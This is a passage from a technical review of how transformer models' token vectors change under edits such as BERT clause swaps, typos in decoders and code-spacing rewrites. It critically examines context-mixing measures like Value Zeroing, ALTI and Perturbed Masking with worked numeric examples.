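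Mohebbi and colleagues say that these correlations rule out a major role for the classifier. This seems fair for word swaps but too strong for clause swaps. Even 10% of the data is 10,000 sentences, and if new neighbours made the conjunction's vector informative, both classifiers would learn to use it. The control also applies only to the saliency scores. The cosine distances involve no training, so they count them as a separate check. That check addresses the classifier's role, but it doesn't test the explanation for why the conjunction's vector changes.

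### Could new neighbours explain both results?

The rest of this argument is our own analysis, not a published result. We return to the sentence "the glass broke and i cut myself" and swap its clauses. The table shows each token's neighbours before and after the swap, with an arrow where a neighbour changes.

| Token | Left neighbour | Right neighbour | Neighbours that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | start → and | glass | 1 |
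| glass | the | broke | 0 |
| broke | glass | and → full stop | 1 |
| and | broke → myself | i → the | 2 |
| i | and → start | cut | 1 |
| cut | i | myself | 0 |
| myself | cut | full stop → and | 1 |
| full stop | myself → broke | end | 1 |

Only "and" loses both its neighbours. If BERT's vectors depend mostly on nearby words, "and" should change the most, even if both sentences are normal.

The contrast is sharper in longer sentences. With ten words in each clause, "and" still loses both neighbours, but the other 20 words and the full stop together lose only 5 of their 42 neighbours (12%), compared with 5 of 14 (36%) in the example about the glass. An average over "other tokens" therefore mostly covers words whose neighbours are unchanged, so we would expect it to be low.

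Word swaps fit the same pattern. Changing "What are you doing out there?" to "What you are doing out there?" gives "you" and "are" a different word on each side. "What" and "doing" each get one new neighbour, and the remaining words get none.

Some evidence suggests that BERT's early layers depend heavily on nearby words. Alleman and colleagues cut sentences into chunks of one to seven words and shuffled the chunks. About as many words changed position with large chunks as with small ones, but large chunks kept more words next to their old neighbours. Shuffling small chunks changed the vectors from the early layers on, while shuffling large chunks had little effect until the deeper layers. A clause swap is a shuffle of two large chunks, so the vectors of the words inside them should change little in the early layers and more in the deeper ones. It would be useful to know how the "nearly no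 change" that Mohebbi and colleagues describe compares with this.

When Alleman and colleagues swapped adjacent words, the swapped words always got new neighbours, but the change in BERT's vectors grew with the number of phrase boundaries the swap crossed. Damage to the grammar must therefore matter as well as new neighbours. Different kinds of tokens may also react differently to the same change of surroundings. In the one sentence pair in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, the vector for the exclamation mark directly after a replaced noun moved by 2.8 (in straight-line distance). The vector for "enjoying" moved further, although the word is three words away from the nearest replaced noun.

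Sentences with a comma before "but" are a harder test of whether immediate neighbours explain the changes. In the sentence about memories, the comma is there in both orders, so swapping the clauses changes only the word after "but" and only the word before the comma. If immediate neighbours fully explained the changes, "but" would change no more in such sentences than the comma or the words at the edges of the clauses. Mohebbi and colleagues do not report separate results for sentences with and without a comma.

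### Why the distance cannot identify the odd sentence

Cosine distance is symmetric, so each token gets the same distance whether we start from the normal sentence or the odd one. A large distance at "and" therefore shows that BERT's vector for "and" differs between the two orders, but it doesn't show which order, if either, BERT treats as abnormal. The vector might hold some information about which clause came first, as it would for two clauses that sound fine in both orders.

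The saliency scores do depend on the labels "original" and "inverted", so they might seem to fill this gap. But they measure how much a token's whole vector contributes, not how much the change in it contributes. To a first approximation, a token helps a classifier to tell the two versions apart in proportion to

g(l) · ( h′(m(i), l) − h(i, l) )

and a token can have both a high saliency score and a large cosine distance while this product is zero. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates and that the classifier is sensitive only to the first, with g = (0.1, 0) for the answer "inverted". We keep g the same for both sentences and ignore the sign of the saliency score.

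| Token | Original vector | Vector after the swap | Saliency (original, after) | Cosine distance | Contribution of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.035 | 0 |
| broke | (0.5, 4) | (1, 4) | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

"And" has the higher saliency and five times the cosine distance, but all the information the classifier uses to tell the sentences apart comes from "broke". BERT's real vectors are unlikely to be this extreme. The objection also applies less to the word-swap results, because Mohebbi and colleagues compared the saliency patterns of the altered and original sentences. For clause swaps, they report only scores averaged over all the examples.

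Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) provide better evidence that the conjunction is informative in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*. They trained a probe on the same version of BERT and the same SentEval tasks. The probe's own attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each token at each layer, and then how much to give each layer. The classifier receives the weighted sum of BERT's vectors.

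On altered sentences in the word-swap task, the probe put most of its weight on the two swapped words. On unaltered ones, it gave more weight to prepositions, determiners and punctuation, where a swap would be easy to notice. On the clause-swap task, it concentrated its weight on the conjunction. The choice of token was fairly stable, but the choice of layer varied a good deal. In the word-swap task, the most heavily weighted layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 layers across the test sentences in one training run and 0.78 in another that differed only in its random starting point. This variation is a further reason to be cautious about the match between curves over the layers.

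If a probe puts most of its weight on "and", the vector for "and" probably contains much of what separates inverted sentences from intact ones. In this respect, Niu and colleagues support the clause-swap result. But they illustrated the patterns with a few example sentences, and they did not measure cosine distances or hold the neighbouring words constant. A vector that encoded only the words on either side of "and" could also help their probe, because some words are more likely than others to start a second clause.

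### Controls that would decide the matter

The simplest control is to split the "other tokens" in the existing data into words at the edges of clauses and words inside them. If the edge words ("the", "broke", "i" and "myself" in the example) change clearly more than "glass" and "cut", then new neighbours affect a token's distance. Oddity at the conjunction could still have an additional effect, but this comparison would show how much of the conjunction's distance new neighbours can explain.

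Other words may also sound odd after the clauses are swapped. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) quotes an inverted sentence in which "Then I decided to treat her just as I would anyone else" comes before "but at first she'd frightened me". The words "then" in the first clause and "at first" in the second sound wrong. They are also at the edges of their clauses, so a large change in their representations would again have two possible explanations.

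A second control uses sentences whose clauses read naturally in either order. The test set probably contains many of these already. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that their swaps can produce acceptable sentences by accident, and human raters classified only 85% of the clause-swap sentences correctly, compared with 98% for word swaps. According to the supplement to *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, these figures come from majority votes on 1,000 random sentences, with an average of only 2.9 usable judgments per clause-swap sentence. If half of the 1,000 were inverted, at most 30% of the inverted sentences read naturally, which assumes that every mistake was an inverted sentence the raters accepted. Even 10% would provide about 500 sentences from the full test set.

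Combining the two ideas gives a cleaner experiment, with short sentences in which the neighbours of "and" either change or stay the same:

| | Natural in both orders | Odd after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of "and" change | anna sang and ben danced | the glass broke and i cut myself |
| Neighbours of "and" stay the same | she liked it and she wanted it | she found it and she ate it |

In the bottom row, "and" stays in fourth place, with "it" on its left and "she" on its right in both orders. If the distance for "and" comes mainly from its neighbours, it should be large in the top row and small in the bottom row. If BERT encodes the oddity of the clause order in "and", the distance should be large in the right-hand column and small in the left-hand one. If "and" encodes the order of the clauses, whether or not that order is strange, its representation should change noticeably in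 all four cases.

The same design works for word swaps. Swapping "quickly" and "left" turns "he quickly left" into "he left quickly", and both are good English. If the vectors for these two words changed direction as much as those for "you" and "are" in "What you are doing out there?", the oddness of that sentence would not be needed to explain the distances.

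## How far does one edit spread to the other tokens?

In three recent decoders that David and colleagues studied in 2026, a typo turns the vector of the mistyped token by about 50 degrees on average, while a token ten places later usually turns by less than 8 degrees. Typos are easier to interpret than the swaps in BERT, because no word moves and only the token right after the typo gets a new left neighbour. We found no experiment that settles whether edits that change a sentence's meaning spread further than typos.

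### One typo in three models

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions. They put typos at up to four positions per prompt, each time replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They then compared the vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, layers 9, 18, 27 and 35 of Qwen3-8B, and layers 28, 29, 40 and 41 of Gemma-4-E4B. The Gemma layers they chose include both ordinary ones and ones in which a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens.

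A typo rotated the mistyped token's representation by an average of 43 to 56 degrees across the models and layers, which is a cosine distance of 0.27 to 0.44. The angle varied a lot between typos, with a standard deviation of 10 to 24 degrees within each model, and showed no consistent trend with depth.

In a decoder, the mistyped token's rotation comes entirely from its change of identity, because the tokens before it are the same in both runs. Even a 50-degree rotation there is not evidence of sentence-specific information. The tokens after the typo keep their identity and position and can change only through attention, so a 5-degree rotation in one of them is evidence of such information.

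David and colleagues measured how the effect fades over the 30 tokens after the typo by dividing each token's angle by the angle at the typo. In Llama, this share fell below 15% within about ten tokens at all four layers, then kept falling slowly. For Qwen3 and Gemma, they report the 15% threshold only for the deepest layer they measured. In Qwen3 at layers 18 and 27, the effect also grew again at some points further from the typo. This happened whether the typo was early, midway or late in the prompt, and David and colleagues do not explain it.

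When the angle falls from 50 degrees to 7.5, the cosine distance falls to about 2.4% of its starting value. Someone looking at a plot of cosine distances could easily get the impression that the edit has no effect beyond the next few tokens.

These curves are also averages over all tokens at each distance from the typo. Suppose that 19 out of 20 tokens at some distance turn by 3 degrees, and the twentieth, perhaps a verb that depends on the edited word, turns by 30. The average is 4.4 degrees, which looks like a faint effect on every token. An average that fades with distance therefore doesn't rule out strong effects on a few distant tokens.

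### Other edits, and two typos at once

For some edits, we can compare the angle at the edited token with the angle that David and colleagues measured at the marker ending the user's message, at layer 31 of Llama. The last column of the table shows our calculation of how much of the edited token's angle remains at that marker.

| Edit | Tokens from edit to marker | Angle at edited token | Angle at marker | Share remaining |
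|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo using a neighbouring key | 10 | 43–56° (all models and layers) | 4.7° | 8–11% |
| Missing space after punctuation | 10 | – | 3.4° | – |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 24.7° | 7.9° | 32% |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 59.9° | 26.4° | 44% |

The angles at the marker don't show whether changing punctuation has a stronger effect than a typo, because the punctuation was right next to the marker and the typos were ten tokens away. To separate the effect of the kind of edit from the effect of distance, David and colleagues divided each edit's effect on later tokens by its effect at the edited token. The resulting curves for the two punctuation edits and the typos nearly overlapped, so they concluded that the effect fades with distance in the same way however severe the edit is.

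We think this is roughly right, but the figures in the table fit it less well. One token after the edit, 32% of the angle remains for the full stop and 44% for the slash. The table and the curves may also come from different prompts, since the curves for punctuation used only 50 prompts.

The shares also suggest that the effect fades because attention favours nearby tokens. Later tokens also have more text to attend to, which dilutes the edit, but this matters very little in a long prompt. If every token attended equally to all the text so far, a typo at token 100 would get 1/101 of the next token's attention and 1/110 of the attention nine tokens after that, a drop of 8%. The measured effect seems to fall by more than half over the same stretch.

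The baseline of 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts applies only to the marker, which is the same token in both prompts. A typo changes the token itself, so the larger angle at a mistyped token (43 to 56 degrees) doesn't show that a typo has a bigger effect than replacing the whole prompt. A fairer baseline for the mistyped token would be the angle between the vectors of two unrelated words in the same position.

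David and colleagues then put two typos in the same prompt and compared their joint effect with the effect of the first typo alone. When the typos were about two tokens apart, the joint effect was about 1.6 times as large. When they were about 15 or 25 tokens apart, the second typo made no difference until its own position. The change spiked there, then settled at 1.8 to 2 times the effect of the first typo alone.

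The causal mask guarantees that the second typo has no effect on the tokens before it, though David and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way the effect fades. The ratio of nearly 2 doesn't show that the two effects simply add together, because the second typo is closer to the tokens after it and should affect them more than the first does. If it moved a token's vector 1.5 times as far as the first typo did, in a perpendicular direction, the joint effect would be √(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 times that of the first typo.

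### Measuring the whole text at once

Another way to track an edit is to compare all of a text's vectors together. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, did this with a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced one token at a time with the vocabulary token whose starting vector had the highest cosine similarity to the original's. For each of 500 reviews, they took the five tokens whose replacement changed the model's input least, which were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. They measured the Euclidean distance between the original and edited review at every layer.

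The average distance grew with depth and fell only at the last layer. Conti and colleagues take the growth as a sign that deeper layers mix the input more. They attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification task.

But their distance does not separate the edited token from the others, so it could grow for different reasons. Suppose a review has 101 tokens, and at an early layer the edited token moves by 1 unit while the rest stay still. At a later layer, the edit has spread: the edited token still moves by 1 unit, and each of the other 100 moves by 0.1. The total distance rises from 1 to √(1 + 100 × 0.1²) = 1.41. It would rise by the same amount if the edit had not spread and the edited token alone moved by 1.41 units.

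Two other features of the study make growth more likely. Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a layer with longer vectors can have larger distances even if the angles stay the same. Conti and colleagues also chose the replacements that made the smallest difference at the input, so the curves start as low as possible.

Tokens with similar starting vectors can still have different meanings. In an example from Conti and colleagues, the closest token to "ashamed" is "embarrassed", and the next closest is "proud". Their edits make only minimal changes to the input vectors, but some could still reverse a sentence's meaning.

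Alleman and colleagues also measured whole sentences, after putting reordered words back in their original places and standardising each coordinate. In one analysis, however, they measured the swapped words separately from the words they had left alone. Swapping two stretches of text that were not phrases changed BERT's vectors more than swapping two phrases of the same lengths, even for the words that stayed in place. Damage to the grammar therefore affected tokens beyond the edit, which a single figure for the whole sentence could not have shown.

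Dividing the distance by the square root of the number of words makes sentences of different lengths comparable when an edit affects every word, but it can mislead when an edit is local. If one word's standardised vector becomes unrelated to its original and no other vector changes, the measure is about √(2/T) for a sentence of T words. That is 0.32 for 20 words and 0.10 for 200, even though one word changed in the same way in both sentences.

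Averaging per-token distances has the opposite disadvantage, because many small turns can add up. If 150 vectors turn by 4 degrees each, their cosine distances sum to slightly more than the distance for one vector that turns by 50 degrees. Whether the edit counts as mostly local depends on whether we care about the typical token or the total change.

Alleman and colleagues also checked what kind of information their distances reflected. They trained probes on normal sentences, then swapped two neighbouring words and measured how much less probability the probes gave to the right answers. When the distances were larger, the probes were only slightly worse at predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, but clearly worse at predicting how far apart two words were in the sentence's grammatical tree. So an equally large change can damage one kind of information much more than another.

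### Measuring only the edited place

Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, measured cosine similarity at the edit and not at later tokens. They rewrote programs in ways that change how a model splits them into tokens but not what the programs do. Six of their rewriting rules change the style of names, and eighteen add spaces. For example, Llama 3 splits the name "sortedLst" into "sorted", "L" and "st", but splits "sorted_lst" into "sorted" and "_lst".

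Li and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. For each changed stretch of code, they compared the vector of its last token before and after the rewrite, in this example "st" and "_lst". The similarity was close to zero at the input, as expected for two different tokens, then rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output. They take the high similarity in the middle layers as a sign that these layers capture the meaning of the code.

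This may be true, but the tokens also share almost all their context, and attention adds similar vectors to both. Middle layers might also give high similarities to any two tokens. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to measure the similarity between two unrelated names in the same place in the program. If that similarity rose just as much, the rise would not show that the model had recognised two spellings of one name.

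The rise seems to conflict with the results for typos, where the angle at the edited token had no trend with depth. But the earliest layer that David and colleagues measured in Llama was layer 8, so they could have missed an earlier rise in similarity. Each *TOKDRIFT* rule also changes every matching place in a program at once, so the vector at one place reflects rewrites earlier in the program as well as its own.

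Two of the spacing rules, adding a space between a closing parenthesis and a full stop and adding a space inside an empty pair of parentheses, kept the similarity low even in the middle layers. Li and colleagues infer that the model treats the versions with and without the space as different in meaning. They also say that these two rules changed the correctness of the models' outputs most often. However, when they discuss the outputs, they list the empty-parentheses rule with two others and leave out the full-stop rule, so their discussion supports the claim only for the empty parentheses.

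Another possible reason the vectors differ is that the rewritten code looks unusual, even though its meaning is the same. In their counts of code on GitHub, a space before the full stop is only 0.06% as common as no space. A space inside empty parentheses is 0.14% as common as no space in Java and 0.09% as common in Python. These are the lowest ratios among the spacing rules they counted. Typos are unusual too, so an experiment on meaning has to control for how unusual the text is.

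Li and colleagues also subtracted the vector before each rewrite from the vector after it, and plotted the differences in two dimensions. Name changes and spacing changes formed clearly separate groups. A cosine distance would not reveal this, because two edits can turn a vector by the same angle in different directions.

### Do edits that change the meaning spread further?

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test we found, in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They chose 1,200 nouns, verbs and adjectives and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences containing them. A second version of each sentence replaced an earlier word with a synonym or an antonym, or added a negation before the chosen word. They then measured the angle between the chosen word's two vectors at the last layer. The chosen word was the same in both versions, so its vector could change only because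 of its context and position.

For larger rewrites, they compared one sentence with four variants. The table gives the average angles in degrees for three of the seven models.

| Edit | Llama 3 | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier word becomes a synonym | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Earlier word becomes an antonym | 22.9 | 23.0 | 25.1 |
| Negation added before the word | 30.4 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
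| Paraphrase of the sentence | 39.2 | 37.5 | 43.2 |
| Active sentence becomes passive | 43.7 | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Same word in different senses | 55.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |

An antonym turned the later word's vector more than a synonym did in all seven models, and a negation turned it even more. In Llama 3, the antonym's effect was 1.5 times the synonym's in degrees and about 2.2 times in cosine distance. This is some evidence that an edit's meaning affects how much it changes later tokens.

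However, paraphrases and passive sentences, which keep the original meaning, turned the vector more than antonyms and negations did. They also change many more words and often move the chosen word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning. But it does show that an edit that preserves the meaning can have a larger effect than one that reverses it.

The comparison between synonyms and antonyms is fairer because both replace a single word. But Mahajan and colleagues did not control how far the replaced word was from the chosen word, and they did not report the angle at the replaced word. If antonyms turned that word's vector 1.5 times as much as synonyms did, the effect would start larger without fading more slowly. An antonym may also fit the rest of the sentence less well than a synonym, which would make the sentence strange as well as different in meaning.

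They did not test typos. David and colleagues found a turn of 4.7 degrees, but at a marker ten tokens after the typo and in a much longer text, so their figure doesn't show that typos spread much less than antonyms. If a typo turns its own token by 50 degrees and 32% to 44% of this remains at the next one, as with the punctuation edits, the next token turns by 16 to 22 degrees. A synonym or an antonym has about the same effect in Llama 3, so the gap between the two studies could come entirely from the marker's distance from the typo.

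*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare edits that preserve meaning with edits that change it. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof computed the covariance between the vectors at every pair of token positions, and summarised how the answer options related to one another and to the rest of the prompt. He did not measure per-token change. Edits that changed the meaning affected these relationships more than superficial controls did. But rewrites that preserved the meaning also had large effects, sometimes larger than edits that changed it. Eliasof says the comparison does not separate meaning from surface form.

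A smaller test used edits that kept the number of tokens the same. One prompt states "Alice is left of Bob" and asks who is on the left. Changing "left of" to "right of" reverses the answer, while renaming the two people Clara and David does not. Across 30 pairs of such edits in Pythia-2.8B and 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the relation had a larger effect late in the model than renaming the people.

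But this test used a measure that depends on which answer is correct. The measure is the covariance between the context and the correct answer minus the covariance between the context and the wrong answer. Suppose the covariance is 0.3 for Alice, the correct answer, and 0.2 for Bob, a difference of 0.1. If the edit makes Bob the correct answer but leaves every vector unchanged, the difference becomes −0.1. Eliasof acknowledges that the measure includes this change of labels. A cosine distance at each unedited token would not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

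We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares typos with changes of meaning at the same distance from the edit. One could start from a sentence such as "The guide said the bridge was safe, so the children crossed it", and replace "safe" in four ways:

| Replacement | Same meaning? | Natural wording? |
|---|---|---|
| secure | roughly | yes |
| sade (typo) | yes, to a reader who spots the typo | no |
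| new | no | yes |
| unsafe | no | yes, until "so the children crossed it" |

The experiment would need many such sentences, with replacements that have the same number of tokens as the original word. For every later token, it should report both the angle of rotation and that angle as a share of the rotation at the replaced word, since an edit that rotates the replaced word more could also rotate later tokens more. "New" should leave a larger share of its effect at "children" and "crossed" than "sade" does if meaning determines how far an edit spreads, and a smaller share if strangeness does.

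## Can the distance also show which tokens supply context?

Cosine distance can also show which tokens supply context, but only if researchers intervene on one token at a time inside the model. Suppose we change "lawyer" to "lawyers" in "The lawyer questioned the judge" and the vector for "judge" changes direction. We can tell that information about the edit reached "judge", but not which token it came from. It could have come directly from "lawyers", or from "questioned", which had received it from "lawyers" in an earlier layer.

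A token can receive a lot of context while supplying very little to other tokens. In the clause-swap experiment on BERT, the large distance at "and" shows that "and" received information about the words around it, but it doesn't show that any other word received information from "and".

### Removing one token's contribution

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces a method called Value Zeroing, which measures what each token supplies to each other token in a single layer. It has five steps:

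1. Run the model normally and save the layer's output vector for every token.
2. Choose a token j and set its value vector to zero in every attention head, but keep all the attention weights.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer from the same input vectors, including the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network.
4. For every token i, compute the cosine distance between its old and new output vectors, and enter it in row i and column j of a matrix.
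5. Repeat this for every other token j.

A row of the matrix shows where one token gets its context, and a column shows which tokens take context from a given token.

This example uses invented numbers and the sentence "lawyers often argue". Its simplified layer has one attention head, two coordinates per vector, and no normalisation or feed-forward network.

| Token | Input vector | Value vector | Attention to "lawyers", "often", "argue" |
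|---|---|---|---|
| lawyers | (2, 4) | (0, 5) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| often | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| argue | (4, 0) | (5, 0) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |

The output vector for "argue" is its input plus the weighted sum of the value vectors:

(4, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (5, 0) = (5, 2.4)

Zeroing the value vector of "lawyers" takes away (0, 2) and leaves (5, 0.4). This is a turn of 21 degrees, or a cosine distance of 0.067. Zeroing "often" takes away only (0, 0.4), which turns the vector by 4 degrees, a distance of 0.002. The same calculation for every pair gives the full matrix:

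| Receiving token | Zero "lawyers" | Zero "often" | Zero "argue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyers | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| often | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| argue | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

"Argue" gives the same attention weight to "lawyers" and "often", but its score for "lawyers" is 30 times its score for "often" because "often" has a short value vector. "Often" supplies almost no context to the other two words, though it receives plenty from them.

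The diagonal measures what a token's own value vector adds through attention. The residual connection carries the token's earlier content through the layer in every run, so the diagonal doesn't measure how much of that content the token keeps. Because some of that content is context from earlier layers, a token with a low score at one layer may still hold a lot of context.

In their evaluations, the researchers rescale the scores in each row to sum to one. "Lawyers" then gets 91% of the total for "argue". If we used angles instead of cosine distances, it would get only 70%.

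### Why not just delete the token?

Deleting a token would change the attention weights of all the others. If we deleted "often" from the example, softmax would rescale the remaining weights for "argue" from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33. The output would be (5.67, 3.33), turned about 5 degrees in the opposite direction from the turn that zeroing causes. Most of this turn would reflect the extra attention to "lawyers", not the loss of "often". Replacing the token's input vector would also change the attention weights, because the layer computes queries and keys from that vector. Value Zeroing avoids this problem by leaving the attention weights unchanged.

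But zeroing a token's value vector could change the direction of other tokens' vectors even when the token supplies nothing distinctive. Suppose that all the value vectors in a sentence have a large part in common, and that one token's value vector equals the average of the others. Zeroing that vector would still remove some of the common part. Replacing it with the average of the others would avoid this.

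Removing a value also has a different effect from replacing it with another. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that giving distant tokens wrong values raised prediction loss about seven times as much as deleting their values. A Value Zeroing score for "lawyers" therefore doesn't measure how far the representation of "argue" would turn if "lawyer" replaced "lawyers".

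The choice of distance seems to matter less. In an appendix, the researchers repeat one evaluation with Euclidean distance and with a distance based on rank correlation. They also normalise the vectors first, to correct for the few coordinates that largely determine cosine similarity in many models. The pattern over the layers stayed the same each time. They suggest this is because they compare each token with itself, not with other tokens, and then look only at relative sizes. Per-token change also compares a token with itself, so it may be similarly robust to the choice of distance. However, the check covers averages over many sentences in BERT, so the top-scoring token in a particular sentence could still depend on the distance.

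### Does Value Zeroing find the right word?

To test the method, the researchers collected 4,276 sentences in which one known word, the cue, determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" requires "do", not "does". They masked the word that depends on the cue, so that BERT had to predict it, and used half the sentences for fine-tuning and half for evaluation. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after.

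They first measured what share of the masked token's total score went to the cue. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other measures of context mixing did in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. The attention-norm from the word-swap study did much better, but a later version that also counts the residual connection and the first normalisation step made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue.

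The researchers say Value Zeroing corrects this impression by including the feed-forward network. The residual connection may matter just as much. The later version of the attention-norm counts the residual connection toward the receiving token's share, which leaves less for the other tokens, while Value Zeroing keeps it the same in both runs.

For the second evaluation, they trained a probe at each layer to predict from the masked token's vector whether the cue was singular or plural. They then correlated the probe's performance with the cue's share of the score across layers. The rank correlation was 0.65 for pre-trained BERT and 0.64 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for attention-norm.

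We give these correlations little weight. With only about a dozen layers, the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be chance. The probe's performance also rose steadily with depth, so the layer number alone would have a correlation with it close to 1. A fairer comparison would use the improvement from one layer to the next, since Value Zeroing measures what a single layer adds. The researchers do note that the probe improved sharply at layers 4 and 9 of fine-tuned BERT, where the cue's share was also higher.

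### Why are the correlations with blanking so low?

The third evaluation compared Value Zeroing scores, combined over all the layers, with BERT's predictions. The researchers replaced one word at a time with a token that stands for an unknown word and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. The rank correlation between these drops and the scores was 0.26 for pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. These were the highest correlations for any method, ahead of the attention-norm at 0.19 and 0.14, but they look low for a method that is supposed to find the words that matter.

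We think rank correlation is a strict measure when only one word matters. Blanking the cue can change the answer completely, as in "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus", where blanking "pictures" lowered fine-tuned BERT's probability for "were" by 0.99. Blanking other words should change little, so their ranking is mostly noise.

Suppose that a sentence has n tokens, that both lists put the cue first, and that the order of the rest is unrelated. If d is the difference between a token's two ranks, the rank correlation is

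ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The cue has d = 0, and the expected value of Σd² for the other n − 1 tokens is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. The expected correlation is then

ρ = 1 − (n − 2)/(n + 1) = 3/(n + 1)

For ten tokens, this is 0.27. So if the researchers computed the correlation within each sentence, even a method that found the cue every time might score no higher than Value Zeroing did. Value Zeroing may still have missed the cue in some sentences, because weak agreement over all the words could give the same figure. Reporting how often the two lists rank the same word first would be more informative.

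There are two other reasons to expect a low figure. Blanking a word changes the attention weights, which Value Zeroing is designed to avoid. A supplied vector can also change the direction of the masked token's representation without affecting the choice between "were" and "is".

Finally, the researchers combined the layers by multiplying their matrices, a technique called rollout. Rollout treats each score as the fraction of a quantity that flows from one token to another. A cosine distance is not such a fraction, even after rescaling, so the combined scores may be less accurate than those for single layers.

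### ALTI: comparing each contribution with the result

A method called ALTI measures contributions without removing anything. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the fact that the output of a layer's attention step is a sum with one vector for each token, plus a constant. The receiving token's own vector in this sum includes the residual connection. Earlier work measured each token's contribution by the Euclidean length of its vector. ALTI instead measures how close the vector is to the output:

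contribution(i, j) ∝ max( 0, ‖y(i)‖₁ − ‖y(i) − t(i, j)‖₁ )

Here y(i) is the output for token i, and t(i, j) is the vector that token j adds to it. The subscript 1 marks Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates.

Ferrando and colleagues wanted to take direction into account partly because of anisotropy. The outputs all point in similar directions, but the vectors summed to produce them vary more in direction, so their lengths alone don't capture how they differ. They chose Manhattan distance because Euclidean distance squares each coordinate, which gives a few very large ones too much influence.

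They tested both changes by deleting the highest-scoring tokens from a text and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. A larger drop means the method found tokens that mattered more to the answer.

| Measure of contribution | BERT, short film reviews | RoBERTa, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| Euclidean distance to output | 0.300 | 0.203 |
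| Manhattan distance to output | 0.317 | 0.266 |

For BERT, nearly all the improvement came from comparing each vector with the output. For RoBERTa, the switch to Manhattan distance helped about as much. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that the switch mattered less in BERT because its representations are less anisotropic. The choice of distance also made no visible difference for Value Zeroing in BERT, but this result may therefore not carry over to other models.

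ALTI and Value Zeroing can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose a token's own part of the sum is (6, 0), token A adds (3, 0) and token B adds (0, 3). The output is (9, 3), and ALTI gives A and B equal contributions. But removing A turns the output by 8 degrees and removing B turns it by 18, so removing B produces about five times the cosine distance. A mostly makes the vector longer, which cosine distance ignores.

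In the blanking evaluation, ALTI's correlations were 0.17 and 0.19, lower than Value Zeroing's. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced Value Zeroing, but ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network, which could be a real disadvantage.

### Masking words in pairs

*Perturbed Masking* finds which tokens supply context by changing the input instead of a layer's value vectors. It masks word i, then masks word j as well, and measures how far the vector for word i moves, usually in Euclidean distance. Word i is hidden in both runs, so the difference reflects only context, not the identity of word i. The distance also includes word j's indirect influence through other words and layers. However, masking word j changes the attention weights, so the distance also includes the effects of what BERT attends to instead.

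The researchers used these distances to guess which words are grammatically linked in 1,000 English sentences. They attached 41.7% of words to the correct word. An untrained BERT scored 10.2%, but attaching every word to the next one scored 35.0%. Using the drop in the probability of the right word instead of the distance between vectors scored 34.1%.

The evidence is weaker for phrase structure. Niu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (2022) that, on two sets of sentences, the method's trees scored only 1.3 and 2.3 points higher than trees that always branch to the right. On the set of short sentences, the method's trees had a similarity score of 78.6 with right-branching trees but only 58.0 with the correct ones.

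They also expected neighbouring words to affect each other less when they were further apart in the grammatical tree. Instead, the correlation between effect and tree distance was weakly positive. *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (2024) reports several major differences between the method's structures and a standard scheme for grammatical links, and these differences have no parallel in linguistic theory.

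These results are evidence against using the distances to infer grammatical structure. The distances may still identify the tokens that supply context, because BERT may rely on words that are informative without being grammatically close. Sentences with a known cue are a better test of whether they do.

### Which cue supplies the context?

Many texts contain several cues. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, applied Value Zeroing to short biographies with two to six words that reveal a person's gender. In one example, "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He" all come before the pronoun "his", which the model has to predict. From a balanced test set of 1,435 texts, they analysed those for which the model chose the right gender.

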